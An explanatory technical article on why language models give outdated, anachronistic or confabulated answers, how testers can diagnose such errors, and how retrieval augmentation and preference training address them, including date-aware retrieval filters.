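# Retrieval augmentation and preference training as remedies for factual and temporal errors in language models

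## Factual and temporal errors, and the two remedies

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Its answers to factual questions are sometimes false. Some of these answers were never true, while others are out of date or describe a different period from the one in the question. Two remedies are common. Retrieval augmentation finds relevant documents and gives them to the model when it answers. Preference training adjusts the model itself, using comparisons between better and worse answers to make the better kind more likely.

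In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, tried Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, a day before its release. By his own account, reprinted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". He showed it news articles, images and search results. Its replies dismissed them as fakes, listed supposed giveaways in genuine Wikipedia entries, and included accusations that he had made the evidence with generative AI. He then noticed he had left the search tool off. With the tool on, the model looked up the news and accepted the date. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), its output also included an apology and a remark on Nvidia's valuation of $4.54 trillion.

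This could have had several causes. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training text probably included almost nothing from the ten months before the test. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions a provider places before the user's words). A missing date cannot fully explain the behavior, though. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the released model to edit a nonfiction piece. Blair's *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes reasoning text in which the model treated the piece as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", even though the system prompt stated the date, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. It is also odd that Karpathy's articles failed where the search tool worked, since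 pasting in articles is a crude form of retrieval augmentation, but one anecdote cannot explain the difference.

### How a model comes to hold facts

Google's *Prompt design strategies* uses the words "The dog jumped over the" to illustrate how a language model generates text. The model first computes a probability for each possible next word, such as 0.77 for "fence", 0.12 for "ledge" and 0.03 for "blanket". It then picks either the most likely word or a random one weighted by the probabilities. Neither step checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

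A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. In training, the model computes probabilities for the next word in stretches of real text, and an algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. Enough documents continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" that the trained model does so too. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) treats such a completion as a sign that the fact is stored somewhere in the weights. A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights alone, with no documents supplied.

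*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. But *LMEnt* (2025) followed models through training and found that they lost some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

Training generally ignores when each document appeared, so a model can learn conflicting statements from different times. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) gives the example of LeBron James, who plays for the Cavaliers in some documents and the Lakers in others. The model may end up with low confidence in both statements, and it has no built-in way to favour the later one.

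Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Set the Clock*. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and checked which year's answers a model's replies matched best. Llama 2's replies best matched the answers for 2019, although its training text ran to September 2022. The likely reason is that people have had longer to repeat older facts on the web. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) offer that explanation in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* for a similar decline in their tests, where accuracy fell over the last years before 2020, well within the period the training text covered.

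A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. The cutoff limits what the model could have learned, but it doesn't mean the model's answers are current to that date. More recent work suggests that when a model gives an outdated answer, the newer fact is often in its weights as well. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which researchers could recover the newer fact from a model that gave the old one by default.

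All of this concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers fine-tune the model on example answers, comparisons or scores to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to. Most parametric memory comes from pretraining. Post-training can add facts too, but it has more influence on which parts of that memory appear in an answer.

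### Kinds of error

An outdated answer was true earlier but not at the time the question is about. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with dated records of who held which post. Asked for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, a Llama 2 model with a cutoff of September 2022 named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff; the right answer was Josh Shapiro. The same model named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, which is a worse mistake than it looks because Tuchel's tenure had ended before the cutoff.

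An anachronism puts a fact, word or attitude into a period where it does not belong, either too late or too early. Llama 2 placed a fact too late when it named Toshiba as the 2020 owner of the computer maker Dynabook, which Sharp owned by then. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, placed one too early when it named Gilbert Stuart as the painter of a 1789 portrait of George Washington. Wallat and colleagues point out that Stuart painted Washington in 1795 and 1796. The Dynabook answer is also outdated, so an error can be both anachronistic and outdated. For repair, the label matters less than whether the right answer was available in training. The training text covered the period of Sharp's ownership but not that of Shapiro's governorship.

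A confabulation is an answer that was never true. When asked for the 2026 coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva, Llama 2 answered Bilić, a name that matches nobody in the club's record. The ratio of confabulations to outdated answers varies a lot between models. On facts that had changed since the cutoff, Elbadry and colleagues counted 864 confabulations from Llama 2 and 355 outdated answers that named a past holder. For Gemma 2 9B, a later and slightly larger model, the counts were 135 and 127. Confabulations outnumbered outdated answers in both models, though both are small by current standards and the counts rely on automatic name matching.

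Errors about today's date are a separate problem. A model cannot learn from its training text what day a user will ask a question, so the software around it has to supply the date. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) asked Gemini for the date in June 2025 through the consumer app, Google AI Studio and a Python program. Only the app gave the right date. According to its reply, the date came from information included with each request. A model's explanation of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the different results.

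A model can also have the right date and still get the order or the arithmetic wrong. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave the current year as 2026 but then put 2027 two years away, after 2028. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake at first but corrected it within the answer, and Gemini 3 answered correctly.

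Another error is accepting a false premise in a question. AI Overviews, for example, have explained the meaning of "you can't lick a badger twice", a made-up idiom. Models also make the opposite error of rejecting a true premise. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* recounts that after the United States captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT and Perplexity told an editor at Wired that the capture had not happened and attributed the question to misinformation. Gemini 3 made a similar error in its exchange with Karpathy. A model that is more inclined to reject false premises may also reject more true ones, at least when they are newer than its training text.

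### An early classification

Wallat and colleagues made one of the earlier attempts to classify such errors. They read wrong answers from two models, identified four categories, and estimated how often each occurred in three models of the GPT-3 generation.

| Category | Example of the error | Alpaca 7B | text-davinci-003 | RedPajama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shift: the answer before or after the right one | Andy Roddick as the player who beat Tim Henman at Wimbledon in 2003 (he did so in 2004) | 5.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
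| Temporal inertia: a long-standing fact outweighs a recent change | The Patriots as Tom Brady's team in 2020 (he had moved to Tampa Bay) | 12.7% | 18.8% | 9.2% |
| Time invariance: the same answer whatever the year | Real Madrid as Cristiano Ronaldo's team in every year | 21.4% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Referencing error: failure on a relative date | "Unknown" as the state Tuscany joined "162 years ago" (Italy, which the model gave when the question said 1859) | 30% | 35% | 11% |

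The rows can't be ranked because their percentages measure different things. The shift figure is how often a model gave the previous or next answer for a fact that had changed. Inertia is how often models missed the latest change. Invariance is a share of relations, each tested over several years. The last row is a drop in performance, not an error rate. It shows how much worse models did, on a different set of questions, when the researchers replaced a year with a phrase like "3 years ago". For that test the researchers took 2021 as the present, because the models gave that year when asked. Alpaca and text-davinci-003 could do the subtraction when asked directly, but still lost accuracy when a factual question depended on it.

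The scheme classifies errors more by suspected cause than by symptom. Saying that Brady is at the Patriots, for example, is an outdated answer, and inertia is a hypothesis about why a model gives it. The scheme has no category for false premises. The rates are now out of date, but the weakness persisted in later models. A year later, *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* tested 18 models, including large ones, and found that they placed well-known facts in time unreliably.

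### What each remedy changes

In retrieval augmentation, a search component finds documents relevant to the question and the software adds them to the prompt, so the model answers "open-book" rather than "closed-book" from memory alone. Google offers this for Gemini as grounding with Google Search. The model's weights don't change, which has advantages. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained twenty facts into a model one after another. Where they had taught a fact by repeating a single statement and the model later failed every question on it, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught afterwards. When they put new invented facts into the same model's prompt, it answered 77.4% of questions that required using them. Supplying a fact in the prompt is therefore much safer than training it into the weights, but it doesn't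 guarantee that the model will use it. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the prompt contradicts what it learned.

Preference training changes which answers a model favours, using pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. For example, if the prompt asks for Tom Brady's team in 2020, a pair could mark "Tampa Bay Buccaneers" as better than "New England Patriots". Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the other, and the developer hopes that with enough pairs the habit carries over to other questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to do this without a separate model that scores answers. Zhao and colleagues showed that such a habit can carry over, using a related method with no rejected answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on correct answers for a chosen year, with no date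 in the prompt. When they chose 2022, its score on new questions, judged by that year's answers, improved by up to 62%. When they chose 2010, the score for that year rose to as much as 2.8 times its original value. They picked training questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, because training on facts it lacks can encourage confabulation. The method mostly makes the model more likely to use facts it has already learned. It would not teach a model from 2022 about the events of 2024, except for any mentioned in the training answers.

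Either remedy can lower the number of wrong answers, but it is harder to tell whether it has removed their cause. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro, with search available, who leads the Department of War, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes the reasoning text behind that answer, which describes the dates in the search results with the phrase "screams alternate reality or satire". Reasoning text is an imperfect guide to what a model computes, and the paper is one user's collection of examples. Still, a test that marked only the final answer would have recorded a success.

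A model can also answer wrongly without having lost the fact from its weights. In the experiment with twenty successive facts, those that the model no longer answered correctly typically kept 69% of the boost in log-probability that training had given them. A fix may remove the cause of an error, compensate for it from outside the weights, or hide it until conditions change, and the number of right answers with search switched on can be the same in all three cases.

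## Finding out why an answer is wrong before choosing a remedy

The choice between retrieval and preference training depends largely on whether the model already has the right fact in its weights. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether it does, but a tester can often find out with ordinary prompts. The tester estimates the model's real cutoff, writes questions from records with start and end dates, asks them closed-book, sorts the wrong answers by whom they name, and then asks the questions again with a date at the start of each.

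### Estimating the real cutoff

If a fact changed after a model's training cutoff, the new version is almost certainly missing from its parametric memory, so knowing the cutoff is enough to explain some errors. Developers often publish a cutoff date, but the model's knowledge can become sparse before then, and the date the model itself gives is often less accurate. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking models about dated news events. The researchers used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports and kept 1,713 that they judged unanswerable before the event. They accepted questions such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare) and rejected ones such as the date of Cinco de Mayo.

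A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Finally, an algorithm divided the scores, in date order, into stretches with different averages. A sharp drop from one stretch to the next suggests that the training text ended there. These are the results for five models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
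|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-OSS-120B is the most worrying case because its scores fell ten months before the cutoff date given by its developer, yet it still attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after the drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its second drop. A model that has learned to decline questions about recent events scores as low as one that has no information about them, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

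Several models have two drops. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these may mark separate stages of training. I would expect such stages to end at different times at different companies, but at least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023.

The cause seems at least as likely to be a change in the questions, or in the web text that all the companies use. For diagnosis, the last drop is the better estimate of the cutoff, and an earlier drop is a sign that the model may know little about the period after it.

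Some developers now publish a cutoff for reliable knowledge as well as one for the full training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), which locates the end of models' financial knowledge, cites an Anthropic disclosure that gives these as February 2025 and July 2025. The benchmark's estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5 matched the months Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge. When a developer publishes both dates, the one for reliable knowledge is the safer starting point.

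The questions on the public leaderboard, PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, run from January 2021 to October 2025, with regular updates planned. They can't locate a later cutoff, so a tester with a newer model may have to write new ones. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) offers a simple rule for reading the results. It averages accuracy over two quarters at a time and takes the cutoff to be the last quarter in which that average stays above a threshold. The threshold is halfway between the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020 and the score from pure guessing. For example, if the model scored 80% for the early period and guessing would score 50%, the threshold would be 65%.

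### Writing questions from dated records

The next step needs facts with recorded start and end dates. Wikidata, a free public database, has many of them. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* takes 8,746 changes of office-holder from it, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each record pairs two consecutive holders of one post. The change had to fall between 2010 and 2024, the earlier holder needed at least 180 days in the post, and the gap or overlap between the two terms could not exceed 60 days.

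The handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012 passed these rules. Stephen Harper's successive terms as prime minister of Canada did not, because the officeholder stayed the same. The GNOME Foundation also failed the rules, because Wikidata listed two current chief executives. These rules catch contradictions within the database but miss dates that are simply wrong. The researchers sampled 200 records to check by hand but had not finished, so the error rate is unknown. A tester who needs only a few hundred questions can check them all by hand.

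To sort wrong answers, the tester needs a full list of each post's holders with their dates, including anyone who took over after the period in the question, because two names per post are too few. It also helps to avoid asking about years when the post changed hands, since two answers would be defensible.

One question per post is not enough either, because a model can place a fact correctly at one date and wrongly at another. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* introduced TimeStress, a dataset of 2,003 well-known facts, to measure this. The researchers gave 18 models a question and its answer, such as "who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", with different dates in front. They compared the probability of the answer after a right date, such as 2011, with its probability after a wrong one, such as 1998. The top five models gave the answer a higher probability after the right date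 in 78–87% of comparisons. A stricter measure counts the facts for which a model separates right from wrong dates perfectly. The best model on this measure, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B, did so for only 11% of facts, and most of the others did so for 3% or less.

The 11% is much lower than an ordinary accuracy score would be. Ordinary accuracy is usually the share of questions answered correctly, with one question per fact. In the stricter measure, the model fails a fact if it loses a single comparison, and each fact came with an average of 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones. A model with an independent 99% chance of winning each comparison would win 200 in a row only 13% of the time. The test is easier than ordinary questioning in one respect, because the model doesn't have to produce the name itself.

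Still, the models sometimes made large errors even on facts they usually got right. Among facts for which a model preferred the right date in at least 95% of comparisons, 6% of the wrong dates that beat a right one were at least three times the length of the period away from its midpoint. For an eight-year presidency, that means at least 24 years from the midpoint. When a model placed a fact perfectly using one kind of date (a year, a month or an exact day), it failed with another kind 28% of the time on average. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but asking about several dates for each post is a simple precaution.

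### Asking closed-book and sorting the answers

The tester now asks the questions with search switched off and no documents in the prompt, starting a new conversation each time so that one answer can't influence the next. Questions about the present should be worded the way users word them, often without a date, as in "Who is the head coach of Inter Milan?" Questions about the past must include a year. The prompt should allow "I don't know" as an answer, and the tester counts those answers separately.

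The tester can then compare each wrong answer with the list of holders. Automatic matching has to allow for other spellings and name orders, such as "Abe Shinzo" for Shinzo Abe. It also needs a category for replies that name nobody. For example, one model in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* answered a question about Sri Lanka's head of state by saying that it is the President.

If the model names an earlier holder and the change came after the cutoff, the model almost certainly never learned about it. If the change came before the cutoff, the model may have missed it, or may have learned it and still favour the older name. The model can name a later holder only when the question is about the past, and this means that the year in the question failed to steer it to the right period. The model must know something about the later holder, but it may or may not know the right one. If the name belongs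 to nobody on the list, the model most likely doesn't know the right name, though it could know it and fail to produce it.

### Asking again with a date

To find out whether the model lacks a fact or has it but doesn't use it, the tester repeats each question with "As of" and a date at the front. If the model now gives the right name, and keeps giving it for other dates in the same term of office, it probably already had the fact.

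A date can have this effect because a model may hold several answers to one question and use the year to choose between them. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied this in four models with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They blocked parts of each model from reading the year and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found that the year changes the model's internal representation of the name "Ronaldo" and also has a direct effect at the last word of the prompt, where the model computes its answer.

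Niwa and colleagues studied only facts that the models already answered correctly for different years, so their results describe what happens when a model answers a dated question correctly. All their prompts put the year first. This may matter because these models process text from left to right, so a year that comes after the name can't change how the model represents the name. That is a good reason to put the date at the start of the question.

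*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* used a date cue to study what it calls parametric temporal conflict, in which a model has the newer fact but favours the older one. The researchers tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. They computed how probable each model made the earlier and the later holder's name, averaged over the pieces of text that make up the name, rather than asking the models to write answers.

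A filter first removed facts that the model seemed to lack, keeping a record only if the newer name had an average probability of at least about 5% per token when the question included a date. A remaining record counted as a conflict if the model favoured the older name without the date and the newer name with it. The researchers then tried a different date cue on the conflicts, a short prefix such as "In 2021:".

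| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts among those records | Conflicts in which the prefix brought out the newer name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% |

The last column covers only the conflict cases, which were selected because one date cue had already worked on them. The 61–81% therefore mainly shows how well the effect survives a change of wording, not the share of outdated answers that a date can fix. For Llama, about 5,780 of the 8,746 records passed the filter, and 596 of those were conflicts. The prefix brought out the newer name in about 480 of the conflicts, which is 8% of the records that passed. Across all 8,746 records, Llama favoured the older name 54% of the time without a date, and the "As of" question reversed only about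 one in seven of those preferences. For the smallest model, it reversed about one in twenty. Many of the preferences that did not change probably involved facts that the models had never learned.

The results were weaker still when the models wrote their own answers. With the date prefix, they produced the newer name in only 1–15% of conflict cases, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so more often without the prefix (21%) than with it (15%). Much of the output described the post or named someone else. Base models are poor at answering questions directly, so a chat model could do much better, but a tester should still judge the date cue by written answers.

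The models' internal states also provide evidence that the newer fact was available. In activation patching, the researchers copied the internal state at the last word of the dated question into the same place in a run without the date. Copying the state at a single layer switched the preference to the newer name in 72–85% of conflict cases, depending on the model. The effect was strongest in the upper layers, and in Llama it peaked at the last one. By that point the model has nearly finished computing its next word, so the patch doesn't show where the fact is stored. In a second experiment, the researchers calculated the average effect of a date and added it to the internal state as a fixed adjustment. This switched 29–62% of conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a random adjustment of the same size.

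The researchers could not reliably detect conflicts automatically, which would have let them add a date only where it helps. They trained a probe to recognise conflicts from the model's internal state. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on posts not used in training. At one setting, the probe for Mistral flagged 146 questions, but only 16 were real conflicts, and it missed 55 others.

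Testers also have to test each new model separately, because they cannot reuse a list of conflicts from another model. The four models had 1,287 conflict records between them, and only six were common to all four.

The date cue is worth testing on questions the model already answers correctly, because it could make some of those answers wrong. In the study's control cases, the prefix left the model's choice unchanged 93–98% of the time. The study's prefix always used a date from the newer holder's term, whereas a live system would supply today's date, which may be well past the model's training cutoff. A model could give the new name after "As of 2021" but still give the old one after today's date, so both are worth testing.

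### Choosing a remedy for each group

Suppose a tester has 200 wrong answers from a chat model (all figures here are invented). Ninety name someone who held the post earlier, 60 name someone who never held it, and 50 name someone who held it later. The tester asks the 90 questions again with a date at the start of each, and the model gets 55 right. That result is optimistic compared with those of the base models above.

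| Wrong answers | Number | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier holder, corrected by the date | 55 | The model has the newer fact but favours the older one | A date in every prompt, or preference training |
| Earlier holder, not corrected | 35 | The newer fact is probably missing | Retrieval |
| Never a holder | 60 | The right fact is probably missing | Retrieval, with abstention when it finds nothing |
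| Later holder | 50 | The model did not use the year in the question | Preference training if the model knows the right name, otherwise retrieval restricted by date |

The cheapest fix for the 55 answers is to have the software add the date to each prompt, provided that today's date works as well as the one in the test. If it doesn't, or if the developer can't control the prompts, preference training is the alternative. Retrieval would probably correct many of these answers too, but the model already has the facts, and looking them up adds cost and new ways to fail.

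For each of the 35 cases, the date the post changed hands needs to be compared with the model's training cutoff. If the change came after the cutoff, the model needs a document, because rewording the question can't produce the new name except by a lucky guess. If the change came earlier, the model may have the fact but not produce it in response to this particular wording. A few other wordings are worth trying, but retrieval is the safer choice because it doesn't depend on whether the model has the fact.

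The tester should also try the date cue on the 60 answers that name someone who never held the post, and move any that it corrects to the first group. For the others, preference training towards the right names is a poor choice because it risks confabulation. Training can still help by making the model more likely to abstain when retrieval finds nothing.

The 50 answers that named a later holder are the hardest to assign, because their questions already contained a year. The tester can move the year to the front, or list several holders and ask which one served at that time. If the model then consistently picks the right name, it probably has the fact, and preference pairs can train it to give the year more weight. The rejected answer in each pair should be a real holder from the wrong period, so that the model can't succeed just by avoiding implausible names. If the model still fails, it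 needs a document about the right period. An ordinary search for the post could easily return a page about the current holder and reinforce the mistake.

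## Setting up retrieval for questions that depend on dates

Most retrieval systems search by topic and ignore dates, so a question about a past office-holder can bring up a page about the present one. To avoid this, the developer has to store dates with the documents and use them when choosing which passages the model sees.

### The steps of the pipeline

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) divides a typical pipeline into four stages: chunking, embedding, reranking and generation. Chunking means splitting documents into passages short enough that several fit in a prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

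Chunking can separate a statement from its date. If a page starts with "Prices as of March 2019" and the prices fill the next three passages, those passages don't show how old the prices are. A safer approach is to store with every passage, in separate fields, when the document was published and, if known, when its statements were true.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces it, and training makes the lists similar for texts on similar subjects. The developer embeds every passage and stores the results in an index. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists or by their inner product (the numbers multiplied pair by pair, then added up). Keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question,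 is older but still useful for names and section numbers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a system can combine the two methods, and that some systems rewrite the question before searching.

This search has to be fast because it covers the whole collection. A reranker is more thorough, reading the question and a candidate passage together and giving the pair a new score. It is also slower, so it is practical only for the few dozen best candidates. Language models used as rerankers can favor certain dates without being asked to. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. Passages with newer dates moved up the ranking.

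The software then assembles the prompt, which should include today's date, the question, and the best passages, each with a number, a source and its dates. The prompt should also include instructions to cite passages by number and to say when they don't contain the answer. The software can turn the numbers into links so that readers can check how old the evidence is, but a link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim.

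### From a weighted sum to a search tool

In the original method, the model did not read all the passages together. It computed an answer's probability separately for each passage, and the system added up the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer and $z$ is one of the $k$ passages that the search ranked highest. The first factor is the probability of retrieving that passage for the question, which grows exponentially with the inner product of their embeddings. The second is the probability of the answer given the question and that passage.

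Suppose a user asks who coaches a club and the search finds three passages, with retrieval probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (all figures here are invented). The first is an old page, and given that page the model assigns 0.85 to the former coach and 0.10 to the present one. Given the two newer pages, it assigns 0.90 and 0.80 to the present coach and 0.05 and 0.10 to the former. The present coach scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.48, and the former coach scores 0.46. The right answer wins narrowly, although the top passage supports the wrong one. If one of the newer pages had been another old one, the former coach would have won. Each passage's weight depends on how well it matches the question, not on when it was written.

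Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that recomputes the sum for every token (a word or piece of a word), so one answer can draw on several passages. When this version wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it gave the most weight to one passage as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and to another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, apparently because the model could finish the titles from parametric memory.

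On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the retrieval system that used one passage at a time got 44.5% exactly right. A closed-book model got 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion parameters and the retrieval system's answering model had only 400 million. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the retrieval system was still right 11.8% of the time. These are old results with small models, but the last one is still a useful warning that a right answer from a retrieval system doesn't prove that the search worked.

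Current systems usually put all the chosen passages into one prompt. The retrieval scores determine which passages are included, but the systems no longer sum over passages with an explicit weight on each, so the model has to weigh them against each other. If two passages disagree because they come from different years, the model can compare them, provided the prompt includes their dates.

Many systems also let the model run the search. Prior and colleagues tested OpenAI and Anthropic models that decided whether to search and wrote their own queries. DeepSeek v3.2 had no built-in search tool, so separate software ran a Google search first and pasted the snippets into the prompt. A model that writes its own queries can include a year, try again after a poor result, or look up when a rule changed. It can also omit the year, or skip the search and answer from parametric memory. Logging the queries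 as well as the answers can help developers find these errors.

### Why similarity ignores time

The simplest reason is that two versions of a statement often have almost the same wording. Before January 1, 2025, German law required a tenant to object to an eviction notice in writing, with a signature. Now an email is enough. The old and new paragraphs differ by a few words, and neither needs to mention the years in which it applied. Their embeddings will be very close, so a date in the question does little to help the search choose between them.

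Dates in the text give retrieval only limited help. *DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a question about the main US foreign policy doctrine just before the Cold War. A search may return a passage on the Truman Doctrine, which came after the Cold War had begun, because the passage is about the right subject and roughly the right time.

They also prove that a rule that uses only symmetric similarity scores can identify that two dates are close, but not which came first. Common similarity measures are symmetric, so 1974 and 1975 get the same score in either order.

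The theorem is correct but has limited bearing on real retrieval. It assumes that the system embeds both dates in the same way, but Lewis and colleagues used one network for questions and another for passages, so swapping the two texts can change the score. A question also contains words such as "before", and a network could in principle learn to place "before 1975" near passages about the 1960s. Ordinary training does not ensure that it will, so the measurements matter more than the proof.

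Chen and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each paired with a question about a period, and had GPT-4o replace exact dates with vague ones, such as "28 July 1914" with "summer of 1914". They then counted how often the top five results included at least one passage from the right period. This hit rate fell from 79.1% to 67.1% with MPNet, a widely used embedding model, and from 55.7% to 45.9% with keyword search.

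Some of the drop may come from errors in the rewriting. In one example, "In June 1941, Germany led an invasion" became "Around the mid-1940s, Germany led an invasion", and the passage fell from 2nd to 15th place. The new wording is wrong as well as vague. Even with exact dates, though, MPNet failed on about one question in five.

### Weighting by recency, and filtering by dates

One common fix is to lower a passage's score as the passage ages. Another is to record the period in which each statement held and remove every passage that doesn't cover the date in the question. Suppose it is 2025 and a collection has three passages on the price of a city's parking permit. The prices and similarities are invented, and for simplicity the similarities don't depend on the year in the question. The last column shows each passage's score, which is its similarity multiplied by $0.5^{\text{age}/2}$, so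 the weight halves every two years.

| Passage from | Price | Price held | Similarity | Score with recency weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €40 | 2019 to 2023 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | €45 | 2024 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2025 | €50 | From 2025 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the 2019 passage first, which is wrong for a question about 2025. Recency weighting corrects this by putting the 2025 passage first. But the weights depend only on the passages' ages, so a question about 2019 also gets the 2025 passage first, and with it the wrong answer, €50.

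The developer could measure age from the year in the question instead of from today. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier system, TempRALM, that adds a score for closeness in time. With the same halving rule, a question about 2019 now gives scores of 0.82, 0.14 and 0.09, and the right passage ranks first. A question about 2023 still fails, because the 2019 passage is four years away and scores 0.21, while the 2024 passage is one year away and scores 0.57. The system would answer €45, although the price was €40 until the end of 2023. Scoring by closeness in time works poorly when a fact stays true for years and then changes suddenly.

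The validity filter gives the right result for all three questions. It keeps a passage only if the date in the question falls within the period when the passage's statement was true. For 2019 and 2023 this leaves the €40 passage, and for 2025 it leaves the €50 one. Similarity is then used to rank only the passages that remain.

The filter needs start and end dates, which nobody has recorded for most documents. A current statement has no end date until someone enters one, so a missed update can leave an outdated document marked as current. If only publication dates are available, a reasonable substitute is to take the latest relevant passage published on or before the date in the question. This also answers all three questions in the example correctly. It fails when nobody wrote about a change until after the date in the question, and it excludes later histories, which are often the best sources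 on a past period.

Recency weighting still makes sense for news, where most questions are about the present and nobody records when each statement stopped being true. Its main weakness there is that someone has to choose how fast the weight falls, and many collections contain facts that need very different rates. A weight that falls over two years changes far too slowly for an exchange rate and far too fast for the height of a mountain.

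### Turning vague expressions into date ranges

A date filter can't compare a question about 1948 with a passage that says only "a few years after the war". DeFuzzRAG runs an ordinary search, then has a small language model estimate a date range for the question and for each retrieved passage. It drops passages whose range doesn't overlap with the question's. If too few remain, it retrieves more and repeats the check. The developer doesn't need to retrain anything or label the collection in advance.

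Chen and colleagues work through a question about Cold War events before 1975. The search returned five passages. The filter removed three that the small model had dated to periods starting in 1978 or 1980. It kept one about détente in the 1970s, because that decade overlaps with the period before 1975, and one comparing the Cold War with the Napoleonic era, because the model had given it a range of 1799 to 1991. A passage with such a wide range will pass almost any date filter, whether or not it helps answer the question.

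These are the hit rates for the top five results, with the average time per question:

| System | Exact dates | Vague dates | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 55.7% | 45.9% | 1.56 |
| MPNet | 79.1% | 67.1% | 0.67 |
| BGE, another embedding model | 79.0% | 74.3% | 1.06 |
| DeFuzzRAG with TinyLlama 1.1B | 78.5% | 69.3% | 1.67 |
| DeFuzzRAG with Llama 2 7B | 81.3% | 77.7% | 2.33 |
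| DeFuzzRAG with OpenChat 3.5 | 80.0% | 78.7% | 2.56 |
| DeFuzzRAG with GPT-4 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 11.14 |

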